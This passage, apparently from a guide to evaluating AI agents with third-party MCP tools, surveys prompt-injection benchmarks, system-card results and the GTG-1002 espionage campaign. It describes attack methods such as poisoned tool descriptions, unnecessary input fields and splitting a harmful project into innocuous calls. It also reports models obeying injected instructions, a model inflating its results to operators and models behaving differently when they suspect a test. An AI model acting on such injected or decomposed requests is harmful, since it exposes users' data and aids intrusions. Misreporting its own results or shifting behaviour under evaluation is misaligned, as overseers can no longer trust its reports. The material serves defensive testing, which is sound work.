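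*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and flagged 5,666 as potentially risky. After running them, the researchers confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools examined, had at least one of three capabilities that a multi-step attack needs. Most of these tools had only one of the three, so an attacker would have to combine several.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how often risky combinations occur. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a registry called ClawHub. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users install in coding agents. A scanner looked for eight capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, and for ten forbidden combinations of these. It passed 651 skills as individually safe. These form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because the two skills together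 had a forbidden combination.

The scanner matched patterns in text, so it could count a skill that merely mentioned credentials as one that used them. The researchers therefore had a person check 200 of the flagged matches with help from two language models. After weighting by how common each kind of match was, only 18% were real risks, with a confidence interval of 11% to 27%. With a further assumption about pairs that match several patterns, this comes to about 4% of all pairs. The reviewer could see the models' verdicts and upheld them in all 159 cases where the two models agreed. The models may have been right each time, but the reviewer may also have deferred to them.

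Wang and colleagues then tested whether Claude models available in spring 2026 would act on these pairs. They gave the models 13 pairs whose two skills could together download a file and run it, and directly asked them to do so. The outcome depended far more on the choice of model than on anything the scanner had measured. Haiku 4.5 started the task in all 39 trials and issued the complete chain of commands in 36. In a stricter rerun with nine trials per model, Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, while Opus 4.7 issued the download command in eight trials but never ran the file.

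They then tested six models from other companies, keeping the request the same and changing only the skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and in 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair. The dangerous pair didn't raise compliance. If anything, installing skills made the models more cautious, though 18 trials per condition is too few to be sure.

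Neither experiment shows that combinations are harmless. The control experiment recorded what the models wrote but gave them no tools to run. In the Claude trials, the agents always had a command line, which can download and run files by itself, so the skills couldn't add any ability the agents lacked. In both experiments, a user openly asked for the harmful action, but the concern about combinations is mostly about innocent requests, where the user wants a summary and the tools together make a leak possible.

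*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) uses a design closer to this. Its test cases start from a sensitive conclusion about someone, which the researchers split into fragments and spread across the results of several tools. No single fragment reveals the conclusion. The user makes an ordinary request that needs all of those tools but never asks for the private fact. In an invented example, an assistant plans someone's week using a pharmacy receipt and a calendar that contains a clinic's address, then mentions the person's illness in a message to their manager. Every tool works properly and the user has permission to use them all, so tests of the individual connectors would find nothing wrong.

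A developer could test for this kind of harm in its own agent by running the same task with the calendar alone, with the receipts alone and with both. If the agent reveals the illness only when it has both, the combination is responsible. This triples the number of runs, and it works only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

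## Testing against hostile or compromised tools

Most connectors in a directory are benign when a developer tests them, so the developer will learn little about attacks by sampling them. The developer has to build hostile tools, or make hostile copies of real ones, and see how the agent responds.

Each test needs an innocent request, something the attacker controls, a goal for the attacker, and a way to check whether the agent reached it. For the office assistant, the request might be to find the cheapest paper supplier and e-mail it for a quote. The tester replaces the colleague's `look_up_supplier` server with a copy whose reply includes an instruction to attach a confidential price list. After the run, the tester checks the sent folder for the attachment.

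The tester should also run the same request with the honest server. An agent that can't use the mail connector won't leak the price list, so without this comparison the tester can't tell whether the agent resisted the attack or just failed to use the tool.

### Where an attacker can put the text

A misleading description may misstate what the tool does, praise the tool so that the model picks it over a legitimate one, or add a step unrelated to the user's request. The tool may also have input fields for information it doesn't need.

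A hostile provider controls everything its tool returns, including fake error messages with instructions for "fixing" the problem. A stranger who e-mails the user controls only the e-mail, so a developer that has tested only malicious e-mails knows little about how the agent would handle a hostile provider.

A tester needs both servers running and a record of every call to catch one server influencing the use of another. For example, a calendar server's description might contain an instruction to send an outside address a copy of every message the model sends through another server. A tester who examines only the calendar server's actions would see nothing wrong.

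### Five public test suites

*We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (Fang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMCP, which turns simulated environments such as a web shop into MCP services. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes five purpose-built servers, some malicious and one merely vulnerable, and reports tests of 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's platform.

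Other researchers started from tools that people use. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered the names, descriptions, input fields or replies of 304 popular tools from Smithery to make 405 hostile ones. The tools really run, so an agent that obeys an instruction to change a file changes a real file in the test workspace. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used real servers for 245 tasks in areas such as financial analysis and web search, and paired each task with one attack.

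In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) focused more on careless server developers. They built small e-mail, document and cryptocurrency workflows, each with a carelessly written server and a hardened one.

| Suite | Servers | Do attacks adapt to the agent? | What runs at once | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: SafeMCP | Simulated | No, six known methods | Tools of one simulated environment | 8 models | 10–67% for the plainest attack |
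| Yang and colleagues: MCPSecBench | Written for the test | No, 15 repeats of each attack | At most the suite's five servers | 3 products | 75–78% for server-side attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues: MSB | Real tools from 25 servers, plus altered copies | No, fixed alterations | Two servers for files and commands, plus the task's tools | 10 models | 20–61%, average 40% |
| Zong and colleagues: MCP-SafetyBench | Real, with attacks added | No, one fixed attack per task | Several on some tasks | 13 models | 30–48% |
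| Hao and Tan: MCP Pitfall Lab | Written for the test | No, 12 templates | One workflow's server, plus a hostile one in some tests | 4 models | 32% overall |

The rates in the last column aren't comparable, because each suite uses different attacks and a different definition of success. They are also out of date, because the newest model tested in any of the suites is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The suites' designs will be more useful to a developer than the rates.

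None of the suites uses the number of connected servers as its main variable, so they provide little evidence on whether risk grows as users turn on more connectors. MSB comes closest because it includes cases with harmless tools alongside the hostile ones. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks often still worked when the agent could choose a harmless tool.

### What a 0% can mean

The suites also use different tests of whether an attack has worked. Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text. That suits attacks meant to make the agent write something vile, but the service would probably not flag a polite e-mail with the price list attached. Zhang and colleagues inspected the workspace afterwards to see whether the agent had, for instance, altered the protected data. Hao and Tan checked the record of tool calls and ignored the agent's own account of what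 it had done.

Yang and colleagues classified each run as a success, a refusal or an execution error, such as a missing file. One of their attacks, an indirect prompt injection, had a 0% success rate and a 0% refusal rate in 15 runs on OpenAI's platform, so by these definitions all 15 must have been execution errors. The 0% success rate is therefore not evidence that the model resisted the attack. Even if all 15 runs had been refusals, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%, by the same sampling bound as before.

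A high attack success rate can also mislead. The most successful attack in MSB adds an input field that the tool doesn't need, and it worked 76.5% of the time on average. In the paper's main example, the field collects the language model's name, which isn't very sensitive. An average that gives this the same weight as deleting a file is little help to a developer deciding whether to launch.

Some attacks in these suites require more than a hostile tool. In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks on the host succeeded 81.94% of the time, but someone who publishes a malicious server doesn't normally control the host. Host attacks make up 12% of the suite. If the 81.94% is an average over cases, excluding them would lower the average success rate from about 40% to roughly 34%. Yang and colleagues also include interception of network traffic, which worked every time in their controlled setting, but the remedy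 for that is better network security.

### How much depends on the attack

Attacks in MSB succeeded against GPT-5 37% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by attack type. GPT-5 obeyed tool replies that impersonated the user in only 0.33% of cases, followed instructions in tool descriptions in 49%, and filled in unnecessary fields in 98.75%. A developer who tested only the impersonation attack would have found almost no failures and missed the other two weaknesses.

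Some of the smallest samples are for the attack in which a legitimate tool fetches poisoned material, which is the attack most like an e-mail from a stranger. It succeeded in 30% of cases against GPT-5 and 75% against DeepSeek-V3.1, but never against five of the ten models. All ten rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on about 20 cases. Several of the models that the attack never succeeded against were also poor at using tools in general. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, completed only 34% of user tasks under attack.

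How well a model resists an attack also seems to depend on the tools it is using. In MCP-SafetyBench, GPT-4o had the lowest attack success rate of all 13 models in web search, at 13%, and the highest in browser automation, at 50%. But there are only 30 browser tasks, and the two areas may contain different mixes of attacks. GPT-4o also completed less than 4% of the web search tasks, which may partly explain why so few attacks succeeded there.

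Results differ on whether combining attacks helps the attacker. In MSB, a hostile tool description followed by a reply that impersonated the user worked 56% of the time, more often than either did alone. Hao and Tan found that success fell from 36.5% for single attacks to 27.3% for compound ones. The results probably differ because "compound" covers two different designs. Two messages that push for the same action give the attacker a second chance, while a chain in which every step has to work gives the agent more opportunities to break it. A test plan should include both kinds.

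Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be easier to attack because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. Zong and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.57 between completing tasks and resisting attacks, but even their best model completed only 21% of tasks, so none of the agents they tested was very competent. More recent models are both more capable and much harder to attack, so the pattern seems to reflect how companies trained models in 2025 rather than a general rule.

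### Testing the fix as well

A defense can lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. When Zhang and colleagues added a classifier for risky tool interactions, average attack success fell from 40% to 29%, but task completion also fell, from 56.5% to 49%. They also report a combined score, the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. The average score barely changed, and GPT-5's fell from 53% to 47%.

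Yang and colleagues found that the same classifier's results depended heavily on the product. On OpenAI's platform, the success rate of an attack in which one tool interferes with another rose from 53% to 87%. Those rates are 8 and 13 successes in 15 runs each, so chance may explain some of the increase. Zong and colleagues put a safety reminder before the user's request. It reduced attacks that steal credentials or run malicious code, but attacks that rely on similar tool names became more successful. The overall success rate fell by only about one percentage point.

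Fixing the server can also backfire. Hao and Tan hardened their three servers by restricting where data could go, checking inputs and keeping better logs. A code scanner then found no remaining problems. In live runs, attacks on the e-mail workflow stopped and attacks on the cryptocurrency workflow fell from 75% to 50%, but attacks on the document workflow rose from 8% to 25%. With only 36 runs, that increase may be noise. Still, a clean scan didn't guarantee a safer agent.

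One of the smaller experiments is a good model for testing a fix. An image attachment contained the attacker's address, and the unhardened server let the agent send a message there in all five runs. With the hardened server, the agent still read the image and sent its message in all five runs, but never to the attacker. These results show the developer that the fix stopped the attack without breaking the task.

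### One surface doesn't predict another

Developers publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The better cards divide the results by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a code repository, a browser or a desktop.

Claude Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attack varied widely between environments. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. In a graphical environment with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards stopped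 the attacks in three. If Anthropic had published only the coding result, readers would have seen a 0% attack success rate and no sign of the vulnerability in the graphical environment.

Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, also had very different results in a browser and with MCP tools. Anthropic tested the browser agent with an adaptive attacker that got 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Yang and colleagues tested the same model in Claude Desktop, where their tool-poisoning attack, which misuses a tool's description, worked in all 15 runs. The attacks surely differ in difficulty and in the harm they do, but nobody could have predicted the Claude Desktop result from the browser results.

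Later browser results look much better. According to VentureBeat's headline on the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Testers don't choose scenarios at random, but even if these were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the true rate could still be about 2.3%.

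These browser figures aren't directly comparable. The 8.0% for Opus 4.5 counts individual attacks, and a rate that counts scenarios with at least one success could be several times higher for the same agent. The 31% was also measured without safeguards, while Anthropic's claim for Opus 5 is about its own software, where safeguards normally run. The improvement is probably large, but a buyer can't calculate its size from these figures.

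Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, offers a benchmark that several developers use. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, also within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures cover 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use.

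The same model can do well on this benchmark and less well on other tests. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result yet. But on Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models.

Some developers publish much less. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had only one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors and gave a single score, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI retired the connector test with Astra because recent models passed nearly all of it. That is a sensible reason, but the test was the one whose name most closely matched third-party tools. The Astra card describes indirect injection as instructions in third-party content and gives no separate figure for hostile tool descriptions.

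### What repeated attempts add

Measuring how often attacks succeed over different numbers of attempts also shows whether an agent's failures are random. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred.

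The simplest explanation is that some scenarios fail after a few attempts while others withstand all hundred. The graphical test of Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, every scenario would almost certainly have failed well before the two-hundredth attempt. This is useful to developers because the scenarios that fail early are the ones to fix.

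A real attacker can adapt after a failed attempt, but a fixed set of attacks can't. An old set also can't target weaknesses specific to a newer model. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's comparison came from Gray Swan's arenas in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so none were written with Astra in mind. A new model may block all the old attacks and still be vulnerable to one that an attacker would find in an afternoon.

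### Does resistance carry over to unseen tools?

A pre-launch claim about an open ecosystem depends on whether the agent has learned to resist instructions from any tool or only to recognise particular attacks in particular places. Its results on tested tools are evidence about untested ones only in the first case.

Some resistance to injection plausibly carries over from one tool to another, because all tool output reaches the model as part of one context. A model that has learned not to follow instructions in a web page may also ignore instructions in a supplier list. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the model then did much better against Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside the company. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting injection across coding, computer use and browser use. Training on only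 a list of known tricks probably wouldn't have helped in so many settings.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would follow instructions it came across while browsing. During a browsing task, an agent found a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

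But the gains were uneven. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, which uses GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the drop was about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests count different things, but it is consistent with the model having improved most against the kind of attacker it had trained with.

The failures described above suggest that a model's resistance to one class of attack, or on one surface, is weak evidence of its resistance on another. Within a single suite, GPT-5 resisted impersonation but gave in to unnecessary input fields. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 78.6% when the surface changed. Moving from one mail connector to another, with the same kind of attack, is a much smaller change. Resistance probably often carries over in that case, but these results don't measure it.

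If attacks rarely succeed across varied scenarios, a developer should be more confident that the agent's safeguards will work against similar tools. But fixed scenarios, however many the developer runs, can't establish an attack success rate for untested tools, because even a thousand attacks through the same five servers test only those five.

### A test on held-out tools

The direct way to answer the question is to hold some tools back. OpenAI did something like this with attackers in its jailbreak tests, where a user tries to talk the model out of its refusals. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. Neither the Astra card nor any of the five suites reports an equivalent test with held-out tools. A developer could run one as follows:

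1. Divide a set of third-party servers into two groups by author, so that two servers by the same person don't end up on opposite sides.
2. Train the agent and tune its filters using only the first group.
3. Freeze the model, its instructions and its filters.
4. Have a separate team make hostile versions of the second group, and add some servers that their authors wrote after the freeze. Public servers may already be in the model's training data, but these can't be.
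5. Attack both groups in the same ways, with an attacker that adapts and has the same number of attempts on each. Record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes as well.

If attacks succeed on 2% of servers in the first group and 3% in the second, resistance has carried over fairly well. If the second figure is 20%, the first figure mostly measures how thoroughly the developer fixed the tools it knew about. The number of servers matters more than the number of attempts. Sixty randomly chosen held-out servers with no successful attack would put an upper bound of about 5% on the share of similar servers that fail the same test.

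MSB would be an easy place to start, because its code is public and it applies the same kinds of alteration to tools from 25 servers. A developer could tune its defenses on 20 of them, test on the other five and repeat with a different five each time. Twenty-five servers are too few for a tight bound, and an attacker can always write a server unlike any of them. But the developer would at least find out whether its results get much worse on servers it didn't use for tuning.

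## Testing misuse by users who add their own tools

A user who wants harmful help can connect a tool for that purpose. Added tools can weaken a misuse safeguard in two ways. The simpler is that they let the agent do more. Without tools, a model may only be able to describe a harmful activity, and the user has to carry it out. With the right tool, the model may carry it out itself. A developer who tolerated a few missed refusals because the agent couldn't do much may have to reconsider once users can add tools.

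Tools can also hide what a task is for. A model refuses when it recognises that a request is harmful. If a user splits a harmful project into many small calls, and a program outside the model keeps track of the whole, each call may look like routine, legitimate professional work.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of misuse by users who added their own tools. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation by a group that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

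The group built its system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. MCP servers let the agent run commands on remote machines, operate a browser, analyse code and check whether a suspected weakness was real. The tools behind these servers were mostly open-source programs for penetration testing, in which a security firm tries to break into a client's systems with permission. The group's own code mainly connected them. Anthropic could not have tested these particular connectors before launch, but a tester could have guessed what kinds of tools an intruder would want.

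The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then gave Claude technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and kept track of the attack between sessions. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. The company spent the next ten days investigating, and banned accounts as it found them. A test that scores one request at a time would probably have missed the campaign, because the evidence was in the pattern of requests.

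Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker, and said that the techniques were all off the shelf. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's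 chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. SC Media listed evidence that would strengthen the account, such as statements from victims or governments, but noted that its absence didn't invalidate Anthropic's claims.

The critics have good reason to doubt the 80% to 90% figure, which outsiders can't check. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques fits Anthropic's own description of the tools, and if anything makes the case more relevant to testing, because other users could connect the same programs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, which also criticizes the lack of detail, describes a small experiment in which Claude Code bluntly refused a request for a program to use in hacking. The safeguard worked against a direct request, which is what most refusal tests use.

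A follow-up from Anthropic suggests that the tools GTG-1002 connected mattered more than the range of techniques it used. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium-risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group attached tools through MCP and chained the stages of an attack together. Anthropic is interpreting its own score, so this doesn't independently support the original account. But if the interpretation is right, a developer who tests each technique separately could badly underestimate what a user can build.

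This kind of misuse may no longer require a state's resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) stated that the same operating model had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. Anthropic picked the most notable cases for that publication, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

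### How often agents refuse

Developers test whether their agents refuse harmful tasks. The table gives refusal rates from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

| Test | Tools supplied | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding, 150 requests | Coding tools from Anthropic's capability tests | 99.3% | No result |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | The standard Claude Code tools | 83.20% without extra instructions, 99.59% with them (49 prompts) | 89.00% with the usual instructions (61 prompts) |
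| Malicious computer use, 112 tasks | Graphical and command-line tools in a sandbox | 88.34% | 93.75% |

The coding requests in the first row had become too easy to reveal differences between recent models. The Claude Code prompts include requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent, and the computer-use tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic changed the set of Claude Code prompts between the two cards, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 refuses less often than Opus 4.6 did with instructions. On the newer set, Opus 4.8 scored 89.42%, almost the same as Opus 5.

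Anthropic also checks that the agent helps with legitimate security work, since an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the malicious requests. Opus 5 succeeded on 99.82% of the permitted requests. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious requests (92.37%) but succeeded on only 91.55% of the permitted ones.

Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 67 of 610 runs of the Claude Code test, which ran each prompt ten times. If these failures were random rather than confined to a few prompts, a user who tried one prompt ten times would have about a 69% chance of at least one run without a refusal, though the model might still do the task badly.

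One of the extra measures for Opus 4.6 depends on a first-party tool. When Claude Code reads a file with its own file-reading tool, the result includes a reminder to consider whether the file is malicious. If a user fetches the file through a custom connector instead, the reminder won't appear unless Anthropic adds it there too, and a test with the standard toolset wouldn't detect this gap. The other measure, additional text in Claude Code's general instructions, doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses.

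In newer tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some cases, the models knowingly helped in small ways with chemical weapons development and other serious crimes.

### Refusal in chat and refusal with tools

AgentHarm and BrowserART, two 2024 sets of harmful agent tasks, gave early evidence that models which refuse a request in chat may still carry it out as agents. Researchers have since measured this difference more carefully by giving a model the same request with and without tools.

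Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request has a chat version, a version with tools and a version that adds pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The model gets five tools in each field, such as one that starts a wire transfer or one that changes a student's grade. A program flags a tool call as unsafe if, for example, the call requests protected data or leaves out a required approval. To check the program, the researchers also ran harmless requests, and it flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of those runs.

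The study's main measure is the share of requests the model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Across five open models, this share ranged from 10% to 52% with ordinary wording. Qwen3-14B had the highest share. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

Command R 7B had the lowest rate of harmful actions, perhaps only because it rarely uses its tools. It called a tool for 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for less than half of the harmless requests.

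Some of the gap may also come from wording, because the tool version of each request names the tools to use, while the chat version doesn't mention tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) got closer to separating these effects by keeping AgentHarm's original requests unchanged and altering only the surrounding instructions and the available tools. The table shows refusal rates for four of the paper's eight open-weight models.

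| Model | Chat only | Told it is an agent, no tools | Sees tools, told to reply in words | Sees tools, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling models that they were agents made little consistent difference to their refusal rates. Showing them the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the instructions asked for an ordinary written reply. Telling them to act lowered the rates further, and the total drop from chat to action ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points.

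The researchers used another model to judge the text of the replies in the first two conditions, and a program that looked for calls to the harmful functions in the last two. Refusal first fell at the point where the scoring method changed, so some of that drop may be an artefact. The scoring method stayed the same across the second drop, from seeing the tools to acting with them.

Commercial models also refuse harmful requests less often when they have tools, but the reported change is smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on three sets of harmful requests. With tools, the average share of requests that models failed to refuse rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for commercial models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average without tools, 13.6%, but it rose to 18.1% with them. A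 developer of a current commercial agent should probably expect a change of a few percentage points, much smaller than the one for Llama-3.1-8B.

None of these experiments matches the case of a user adding a connector, because they compare a model with tools to one without, and the office assistant already has a browser and a code tool. Rodríguez and colleagues always showed the harmful functions together with seven generic tools, so their results can't separate the effect of a particularly useful tool from the effect of having any tools at all.

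### How much added tools help

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) measured what tools add to an agent's ability on harmless desktop tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. It compared an agent's performance using only the mouse and keyboard with its performance when it could also call MCP tools from a collection of 158.

With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7.4% to 20.5%. A tester who ran either model without the tools would have underestimated its success rate with them by more than half. Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of 50 steps, rose only from 40.1% to 43.3%. These are all 2025 models, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment still shows that the same model can look much more capable with different tools.

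The agent's success also depended on which tools it had. Gemini's success rate rose from 6.3% to 24.9% on tasks where reviewers had judged that a tool would help, and stayed at about 10% on the others. For these results, the researchers showed Gemini only the tools relevant to the current application. When they showed it all 158 tools at once, its overall success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. A developer who tests misuse by switching on every tool in a directory may therefore underestimate how often misuse succeeds, because a determined user would connect only the few tools the job needs.

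Developers use dangerous-capability tests to judge whether a model could substantially help someone carry out, say, a cyberattack. If the model fails such a test with the developer's own tools, the result is a lower bound on what it could do with tools that users add. The developer should either state which tools the model had or repeat the test with better ones.

Anthropic's test of political influence campaigns comes close to the second option. Anthropic built simulated social media platforms and gave the model tools to create accounts, post messages and track the results. It then ran a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, which had received less training to refuse harmful requests, to find out how well the model could run a campaign if it did not refuse. This version's median scores in two scenarios were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32, and Anthropic concluded that a real campaign would still need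 substantial human direction. The fully trained version refused both tasks.

This usefully separates ability from willingness. But Anthropic varied the size of the campaign rather than the kinds of tools, so the scores don't show how much a better set of tools would add.

### Does a code tool already cover this?

A reasonable objection to this extra testing is that many connectors are thin wrappers around programs or web services that a good coding agent could use directly. If the developer has already tested the agent with a command line and internet access, connectors may add convenience but little new ability.

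The GTG-1002 case partly supports this. According to Guru and colleagues, the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for penetration testing. Claude Code can run commands, so it could probably have used many of the same programs without MCP. OSWorld-MCP also offers some support. Its mouse-and-keyboard condition had no code tool. The model that gained so much from the tools, o3, had also written the code behind some of them, since 72 of the candidate tools came from working code it wrote to solve the benchmark's own tasks.

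But a connector can supply things that code can't produce, such as a login to a private database, a paid service or a link to physical equipment. It can also get around limits on the code tool. A developer may restrict which addresses the code sandbox can contact, but a custom MCP server runs on someone else's machine, where those restrictions don't apply. Even when code could do the same job, a ready-made tool may let the agent finish in one step instead of twenty, with fewer chances to make a mistake.

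A developer could settle this for its own agent by running the same tasks with neither a code tool nor connectors, with each one alone, and with both. The most important comparison is between the code tool alone and the code tool plus connectors. If the agent completes 60% of tasks with the code tool and 62% with both, the developer's existing tests already cover most of the risk from that type of connector, but they don't if the second figure is 85%. The result will vary by type of tool. The code tool may be enough for public web services but nearly useless for laboratory equipment or private records. OSWorld-MCP can't be used to settle the question because it has no code tool.

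### A test with and without the tools

A developer can test the kinds of tools that would help most with a particular harm:

1. Choose a specific harm. "Misuse" is too broad to test, whereas "compiling files on private individuals" suggests definite tasks and a definite result to look for.
2. Ask people who know the field which types of tools would help most. They should consider what the agent lacks, such as access to records, rather than what happens to be in the directory.
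3. Build stand-ins for those tools. A stand-in accepts the same requests as a real tool and returns realistic but invented data, so nobody gets hurt if the agent complies.
4. Run the same tasks with the agent's default tools, with an unrelated connector added, and with the stand-ins added. Keep the wording, the time limit and the number of attempts the same.
5. Record how often the released agent refuses. Measure ability separately with a helpful-only version, and include permitted tasks that use the same tools.

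The unrelated connector shows whether any extra tool changes the agent's behaviour, as unrelated skills seemed to do in Wang and colleagues' control experiment.

For the office assistant, the developer might build a stand-in for a service that searches personal records. Invented results could look like this:

| Configuration | Released agent refuses | Helpful-only version completes the task |
|---|---|---|
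| Default tools | 94% | 20% |
| Default tools and a unit converter | 94% | 20% |
| Default tools and the record-search stand-in | 80% | 65% |

If the released agent does as well as the helpful-only version whenever it doesn't refuse, it will complete about 1.2% of harmful tasks with its default tools (6% of 20%) and 13% with the added one. Harmful completions would then be about eleven times as common, although refusal has fallen by only 14 points. Readers need both columns to see this increase. The developer should publish the result for the worst type of tool rather than an average over several, because a malicious user can choose what to connect.

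As in the injection tests, the tester should judge whether the agent completed the task from the record of calls and the state of the simulated service. The tester should not rely on the agent's own summary, because it may be false, as some of Claude's reports to GTG-1002's operators were.

Stand-ins also need to be convincing. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, and that this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse. An agent that notices that everyone in a database is called Jane Doe may refuse because it suspects a test rather than because the request is harmful. Slow replies, missing records and occasional errors would make a stand-in more believable, and the tester should check the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected it was fake.

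The tests should include tasks in which no single request reveals the harmful purpose. The agent will probably refuse few of these requests, and better refusal training may not help much, because honest users need the same tool calls. If the agent can complete a whole harmful project through such requests, the developer can't rely on refusal to prevent that harm and will need a safeguard that covers many requests together, such as account monitoring.

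## What a directory review shows, and how connectors change afterwards

A developer can make the ecosystem smaller by reviewing connectors and limiting its directory to those that pass. What a customer can learn from a listing depends on what the reviewer checked and whether the connector has changed since the review.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

When someone submits a server to Claude's directory, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with the directory's policy and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. Connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users may then get a slower review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Those that pass get the Verified label. The third label, Custom, marks connectors that users add themselves.

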